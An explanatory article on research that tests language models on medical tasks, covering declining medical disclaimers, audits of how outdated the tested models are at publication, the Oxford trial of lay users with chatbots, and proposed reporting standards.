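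OpenAI's own figures are more encouraging but measure other things. Its announcement of GPT-6 Astra reports that the hallucination rate on an internal benchmark fell from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 4.2% for Astra. This seems to be the test of whether a model makes false claims about its own capabilities, for which the announcement describes a threefold improvement. OpenAI also reported in June 2026 that the share of ChatGPT's health responses with a suspected factual problem had fallen by 71% in two months. It didn't give the share itself, so the fall could have been from 10% to 2.9%, for example, or from 1% to 0.29%.

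### The disappearing disclaimer

Early ChatGPT replies sometimes included a statement that it was an AI and couldn't give medical advice, which revealed their source. Ayers and colleagues had to delete such statements before their raters saw the replies. *A longitudinal analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested how often models from different years still included these statements. The details here come from the July preprint, *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*.

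The researchers compiled 500 questions that people commonly search for online, 100 each on symptoms, emergencies, medication, mental health and test results. They put every question to each model three times through the API between February and April 2025. An answer counted as having a disclaimer only if it included an explicit statement that the model wasn't a medical professional or wasn't qualified to give medical advice, so advice to consult a doctor wasn't enough.

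| Release year | Average share of answers with a disclaimer | Individual models |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% | GPT-3.5 Turbo 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% | GPT-4 16.5%, GPT-4 Turbo 14.7%, Grok Beta 6% |
| 2024 | 7.5% | Gemini 1.5 Flash 57.2%, Claude 3 Opus 7.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% | Gemini 2.0 Flash 2.1%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.8%, GPT-4.5 0%, Grok 3 0% |

The yearly averages make the decline look smoother than it was. The 2022 figure comes from one model, and Gemini 1.5 Flash accounts for most of the 2024 figure. If the 2024 figure is a simple average of that year's nine models, the other eight averaged about 1.3%. Most developers had therefore almost eliminated these statements a year earlier than the averages suggest. Among OpenAI's models, the rate fell from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to zero for GPT-4.5.

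Even for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the disclaimer helped readers recognize machine-written answers only on some topics. It appeared in 80.7% of answers about mental health but in 0.3% of those about medication.

Sharma and colleagues also sent the models mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin, and reported that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't fit the preprint's other results. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a 2025 model, included disclaimers for 68.8% of the chest X-rays and about 26% of the other images. Averaging the four 2025 models gives about 10%, a much smaller decline than the one reported.

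Other studies found far more disclaimers, partly because they defined the term differently. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, 99% of answers had a disclaimer or advice to seek care. The two results are compatible if models stopped describing themselves as unqualified but still advised people to see a doctor. Such advice is a weaker sign of machine authorship, because clinicians give it too.

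The definition of a disclaimer doesn't fully explain why the rates differ. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* used a definition close to Sharma's and found disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about children's hip X-rays. In Sharma's tests, GPT-4o's rate for mammograms fell from 11.7% for the May 2024 version to zero for the November version. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet added a disclaimer to every answer to a written question about back pain but to none of their answers about images. The wording of the question and the choice between website and API may both affect the rate, and Sharma and colleagues tested only the API.

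The causes of the decline are uncertain, because developers don't publish most details of their safety training. Sharma and colleagues found that models that interpreted the images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers, but newer models were also generally more accurate, so accuracy may not be the reason. Developers also have an incentive to remove warnings that users find tiresome. OpenAI lists being less likely to add "excessive or unnecessarily judgmental caveats" among GPT-6 Astra's improvements.

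## How old the tested models are when studies appear

Gao and colleagues posted their experiment on abstracts twelve days after OpenAI released the version of ChatGPT they had tested. Few later studies have appeared that quickly. Carenzo and colleagues' test of GPT-4 on discharge summaries appeared in 2026, more than two years after the model's release. A study's evaluation lag is the time between the release of the newest model it tests and the study's publication. Three audits from 2026 measured this lag, or something close to it, in thousands of papers.

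### A growing lag in medical papers

In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) searched PubMed for papers on language models in healthcare and found 11,628 from January 2023 to June 2026. They could calculate how old the tested model was at publication for only about half of these (5,775), because the others didn't name a datable model in the title or abstract. The mean age grew from 1.33 quarters (about four months) in early 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in the second quarter of 2026.

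The lag was bound to start low, since ChatGPT was only a month old when 2023 began. Some of the later growth was also inevitable, because a model that gets no updates ages three months every quarter. Bin Tareaf and colleagues therefore calculated how much the lag would have grown if researchers had never changed which models they tested.

Suppose half of the papers in early 2023 tested model A and half tested model B, and both models were one quarter old. Model A gets no updates, while model B's developer updates it often enough to keep its lag at one quarter. Ten quarters later, model A's lag is 11 quarters. If the papers were still evenly split, the mean lag would be 6 quarters, a rise of 0.5 per quarter. If only a fifth still tested model A, the mean lag would be 3 quarters, a rise of 0.2 per quarter. The move to model B would have offset 60% of the growth.

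In the real data, the lag would have grown by 0.753 quarters per quarter if papers had kept testing the same mix of models as in 2023. It actually grew by 0.329, so

share offset by newer choices = 1 − 0.329 / 0.753 = 56%

with a 95% confidence interval of 50% to 65%. Researchers did move to newer models, but at little more than half the speed needed to keep the lag constant.

These figures can make the tested models look newer than they are, because Bin Tareaf and colleagues grouped models into families and dated each family by its latest release. For example, Williams and colleagues tested gpt-4-0613 on emergency department notes. If a paper from July 2025 tested the same version, this method would give it a lag of one quarter, because GPT-4.1 belongs to the same family and came out in the previous quarter, even though gpt-4-0613 would be two years old.

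When Bin Tareaf and colleagues instead dated each model family by its first release, the lag grew by 0.673 quarters per quarter. If studies had kept testing the same mix of families, the lag would have grown by a full quarter each quarter, so switching to newer families would have offset only about a third of that growth.

Other parts of the method make the lag look longer than it was. The software counted any mention of "ChatGPT" without a version number as GPT-3.5, and the researchers' list has no GPT-3.5 release after early 2023. A 2026 paper whose abstract mentions only "ChatGPT" therefore gets a lag of about three years, even if the website was running a version of GPT-5. The search pattern for GPT-4, as printed in the supplement, also misses the common spelling "ChatGPT-4", which the software would count as GPT-3.5 too. The list of releases stops at the end of 2025, so models from 2026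 look older than they were.

The audit found 2,070 records that named GPT-3.5 or ChatGPT, with a median lag of eight quarters. An unknown number of these must be tests of newer models. GPT-3.5 was the most tested model in early research, though. *Analyzing evaluation methods for large language models in the medical field* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 142 studies from the first nine months of 2023, and GPT-3.5 accounted for 114 of the 219 models tested.

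### Why randomized trials test older models

Randomized trials had some of the longest lags. In Bin Tareaf's data, the median trial tested a model released seven quarters earlier, compared with one quarter for the median preprint. Such trials are rare. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) identified 4,609 clinical studies up to September 2025. Only 1,048 used data from real patients, and 19 of those were prospective randomized trials.

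Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the lag in trials to the choice of model rather than to how long trials take. Of the 58 trials with a known lag, 36 had tested a model family with no new release since 2023. The other 22 had about the same lag as other kinds of study.

That comparison doesn't rule out slowness as the cause. A trial of ChatGPT that began in 2023 and took two years to publish would fall into the group with discontinued models partly because it was slow. For a trial of the original GPT-4 that began at the same time, the dating rule would use the release date of GPT-4.1, which hides most of the delay. Eleven of the 22 trials in the second group named GPT-4.

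### Most models had a successor before submission

In *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) tried to date the specific model version each paper tested and left out papers that didn't identify their model well enough. The audit covers 1,845 publications from 2023 to November 2026, about three quarters of them on health. The newest model each paper tested had a median age of 474 days at publication.

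| Year of publication | Median age of the newest model tested | Published after a successor's release |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 246 days | 68.9% |
| 2024 | 482 days | 90.4% |
| 2025 | 557 days | 91.9% |
| 2026 (to 28 November) | 531 days | 97.0% |

The median age of the tested models fell slightly in 2026, but more of them had a successor, meaning a later version from the same developer. A successor isn't necessarily better at the task studied, and its release doesn't make the study's findings wrong.

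Gabashvili then checked whether the tested models already had successors when the papers were submitted. The check covered 538 journal articles with a recorded submission date and an identifiable successor to the model tested. The successor was already out for 398 of them (74%) at submission and for 494 (92%) at publication. Faster publication would not have put 80.6% of those 494 articles ahead of the successor, because it was released before they were submitted.

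The models were a median of 299 days old at submission, and publication took a median of another 137 days. In the quarter of articles with the oldest models, the models were on average 719 days older at publication than in the quarter with the youngest, and 606 days of that gap already existed at submission.

But the submission date is when the article reached the journal that published it. If other journals had rejected it first, the months it spent with them count as time before submission, so peer review as a whole may cause more of the delay than these figures suggest. The rest of the 299 days could have come from choosing a model late, getting ethical approval, collecting data or writing. Publication records can't separate these causes, and only a third of the journal articles had a submission date.

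Preprints tested somewhat newer models, with a median age of 218 days at posting. After adjustment for year and for how Gabashvili found the papers, their models were 109 days younger than those in journal articles at submission. The difference was no longer significant after further adjustment for the model and the field, so it is uncertain whether preprint authors work faster.

In the health papers Gabashvili audited, the median model age was 14.2 months and the mean was 16.0. An analysis of 5,343 medical papers by Kim and colleagues, which Gabashvili cites, used a different method and found the same median.

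### Distance in capability

A model's age doesn't show how much worse it is than the newest models. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured that gap directly in *Frontier Lag*, an audit of 18,574 papers on medicine, law, education, programming, science and other subjects. They posted it in May 2026 and revised it in September.

They scored models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. For each paper,

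gap = score of the best public model at the time of the test − score of the best model tested

The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers whose model had a score. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart in 2025, differ by 7.9 points. The gap grew by about 4 points a year.

Two assumptions have a large effect on the 10.45. The first concerns the test date, which only 18.4% of the full texts gave. For the other papers, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed the test took place 180 days before publication, roughly the usual time from submission to publication. Most tests must have happened before submission, when the best available model was weaker, so the assumption probably overstates the gap.

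The second assumption is that plain "ChatGPT" means GPT-3.5, as in Bin Tareaf's audit. Gringras and Salahshoor checked this against 189 papers whose full text identified the OpenAI model. The assumption made the gap too large in 119 and never made it too small.

| How the gap was calculated | Median gap in points |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 10.45 |
| Test assumed to be on the day of publication | 14.84 |
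| Test assumed to be a year before publication | 3.83 |
| Only papers that give the date of the test | 3.52 |
| Plain "ChatGPT" interpreted according to the date | 9.01 |
| Papers that mention plain "ChatGPT" left out | 7.49 |
| Plain "ChatGPT" taken as the best model ChatGPT offered at the time | 2.21 |

The median was above zero in every version, so the typical paper tested a model weaker than the best one available, though how much weaker is uncertain. The 3.52 figure doesn't rely on guessed dates, but it comes from only 746 papers, and authors who report dates may also choose their models more carefully.

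Gringras and Salahshoor also found that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general, not about the model tested (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%). A language model classified the abstracts, and the researchers corrected its result using 231 papers that two people had read. Because the two readers sometimes disagreed, the estimate would be 50.2% using only one reader's classifications and 58.6% using only the other's. The odds of a general conclusion rose by 23% with each year of publication.

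Suppose researchers test GPT-4o mini on a set of cases without web search and conclude in their abstract that language models fail at diagnosis. A physician who reads only the abstract can't know that the result concerns a small model from 2024. The experiment may be sound, but it doesn't support a conclusion about language models in general.

In the audit, papers with negative conclusions had a gap 0.29 points smaller than papers with positive ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The audit therefore doesn't support critics' frequent suspicion that negative findings generally result from weak models.

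### How a result goes out of date

The most obvious cause is that a newer model replaces the one tested. The newer model could do better or worse on the same task. In Naser's test, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 invented a larger share of its references than Haiku 3.5 had. Once a successor is released, an old error rate may therefore be too high or too low for current use.

OpenAI has retired the early GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions, so a disputed result from 2023 may be impossible to resolve. Meta released the weights of its Llama models, so anyone who kept a copy can still run them.

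A model can also change while its name stays the same. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. When asked whether a number was prime, the March version was right 84% of the time and the June version 51%. Accuracy fell partly because the June version was less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. GPT-3.5 improved on the same task over those three months.

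OpenAI had announced the June version but had not warned of this change. A hospital whose software requested "gpt-4" without a date would have switched versions without changing anything in its own software.

Language models can also give different answers to the same question by chance. Researchers can tell chance from a real change only by asking each question several times, which few early studies did. In Lee's review, 47 of the 62 studies that used exam questions asked each question only once, as did 63 of the 89 in which medical professionals judged the answers.

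Missing details in a paper make its results age faster, because later readers can't work out what they apply to. Estimates of how many papers report the version vary widely:

- An earlier audit of 159 papers in leading medical journals, which Gringras and Salahshoor cite, found that 96.9% reported the model version, but only 50.9% the date of the queries.
- Bin Tareaf and colleagues found a version, date or similar detail in the title or abstract of 67.8% of papers that named a model, but in only 50.0% of randomized trials.
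- Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, found full reporting of the version in 17 of 74 trial reports, or 23%.

The last figure is low partly because the standard was strict. To count as fully reported, a trial also had to state whether the version changed during the trial and whether earlier supporting studies had used the same version. Bin Tareaf's 50.0% may be too high, since some of those trials may give the version in the full text.

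A model's settings matter as well as its version. Many reasoning models let the user turn the reasoning off. Gringras and Salahshoor found that 21.2% of the full texts of papers testing such models stated whether reasoning was on. Only 5.6% of papers on models that can use tools, such as web search, reported whether the model had access to them. Without that detail, a reader can't tell whether a finding about outdated advice applies to the model with web search or without it.

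### The Oxford trial

A University of Oxford trial shows why critics and researchers can disagree about whether it matters that a study tested an old model. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Its 1,298 participants, all UK adults, worked through medical scenarios as if they were at home. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance.

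The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models and ran a simulation in which GPT-4o played the patient.

| Who worked through the scenarios | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
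|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| The models with a simulated patient | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group on either measure. They did worse on the first, naming a relevant condition, where the control group's odds of success were 1.76 times theirs.

Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* reports that Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, criticized the trial for testing only these three models. By then, OpenAI had upgraded ChatGPT to GPT-5.2 and Meta had released Llama 4. Axios notes that Command R+ gets far less attention than Claude or Gemini.

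The trial used recent models. GPT-4o was three to five months old when the researchers collected their data, between 21 August and 14 October 2024. It was 21 months old at publication, the same as the median for randomized trials in Bin Tareaf's audit. About 16 of those months came after the last participant finished, so the choice of model can't explain this trial's lag. Under Bin Tareaf's dating rule, the lag would be only three quarters of a year, because GPT-4o belongs to the same family as GPT-4.1.

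Bean and colleagues attributed much of the failure to how people and models exchanged information. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final answers contained an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so people picked out the right suggestions only slightly better than chance. The models also misjudged the context at times, and one gave a participant the Australian emergency number. Axios' summary attributes the wrong advice mostly to how users asked their questions and leaves out the models' role.

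When given the whole scenario, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, so a model with perfect medical knowledge could gain only about five percentage points there. The objection would be strong if the models had failed because they didn't know enough medicine. Better medical judgement could help much more with choosing the level of care, which the models alone got right 56.3% of the time.

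Newer models may also be better at conversation. A model that asked about missing symptoms and clearly named the most likely condition could help people more, even if its medical knowledge were no better than GPT-4o's. The trial can't show whether current models do this. Finding out would require repeating it with real people, because simulated patients did far better than the real participants at naming a condition.

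Academic trials are still useful, even though companies test their own products much faster. Julia Powles, a law professor at UCLA, told Axios that the only checks on AI development are inside the companies. OpenAI, for example, chose the questions used to compare its health answers with physicians'.

### What stays useful

A sound result remains true of the version and settings tested, even if later models perform differently. One example is Williams and colleagues' count of the errors in GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency department visits. Hospitals that still run an old version need such results, and researchers need them to measure progress. Gabashvili warns against treating a model's newness as a measure of quality, because this could discourage replication and deliberate tests of older models.

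A study's methods stay useful longer than its error rates. The rules that Williams and colleagues used to separate omissions, hallucinations and inaccuracies work for any model's summaries. The Oxford scenarios and the answers that physicians agreed on can also be reused to test any model. But if the scenarios have been public for long, a new model may have been trained on them, so researchers should add some unpublished ones.

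Human baselines can also remain useful for testing newer models. Researchers could count the errors in a new model's summaries of the UCSF hospital stays and compare them with the error counts for the physicians' summaries. The new reviewers would need to apply the rules as the original reviewers did, or recheck some of the physicians' summaries.

The Oxford control group is a less durable baseline because its members could use any source, and search engines now often put an AI-written summary above the results. A control group recruited today would probably use AI without opening a chatbot, so a new trial would need a new control group.

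### Proposed remedies

Better reporting is the easiest remedy. Bin Tareaf and colleagues want every trial to state the model version, the date of access and the settings that control how the model generates text, and want journals to check this at submission. Gabashvili suggests also giving the date of the last test, which would show whether researchers deliberately used an old model or took a long time to publish.

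Medical journals already have reporting standards for AI. CONSORT-AI, a 2020 checklist for randomized trials, includes the version of the algorithm. But only 9 of the 74 trial reports in Ko's review cited it, and those nine still had major gaps in technical details. CONSORT-AI was written for earlier kinds of AI, and it doesn't cover the standing instructions given to a chatbot, the generation settings, or whether the researchers used a website or an API. Ko and colleagues recommend extending it to include these details. A newer standard, TRIPOD-LLM, was written for language models but not specifically for trials.

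Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for studies that test an existing model on a practical task. Its items include the exact version, the date, the prompt, any tools or search, and the number of runs per question. They estimate that the three most important items would add about two sentences to most papers.

Gringras and Salahshoor haven't settled which missing details should lead journals to reject a paper. Their paper proposes rejection if any one of three is missing: the model version, the level of capability the authors claim to be testing, or whether reasoning was on. The checklist's separate specification proposes it for a missing version or test date. The test date seems the better choice, because without it Gringras and Salahshoor had to guess when most of the tests in their own audit had taken place.

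Reporting makes old results easier to interpret but doesn't get them to readers sooner. To shorten the delay, Gabashvili proposes that researchers release their data, prompts, code and model outputs before formal publication, where they are allowed to share them. In medicine, restrictions on sharing patient records limit what they can release. Readers would also see the results before reviewers had checked them, so mistakes could spread before anyone corrected them.

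Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest that researchers name the newest model when they register a trial and adapt later, or treat the model as a replaceable part. The Oxford trial could have switched to a new version halfway, but the estimate for each version would have been less precise. With 300 people using one version and a success rate of 40%, the 95% margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points. With 150 people on each of two versions, it is about 7.8 points for each. Researchers could combine the two groups to recover the precision, but the result would then describe a mixture of the two versions rather than a model anyone uses.

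A review of published studies is easier to update. Bin Tareaf and colleagues released their audit code so that others can rerun it as new papers appear. Gringras and Salahshoor built a website that takes a paper's DOI and shows how far its model was from the best one available, and they plan to repeat their audit in 2028.

Money may limit all of this, because the best models usually cost more to use. Gringras and Salahshoor want research funders to pay explicitly for API access. Without it, they argue, independent academic groups may keep testing older models that are free to use, while well-funded groups with close ties to the industry test the newest ones.
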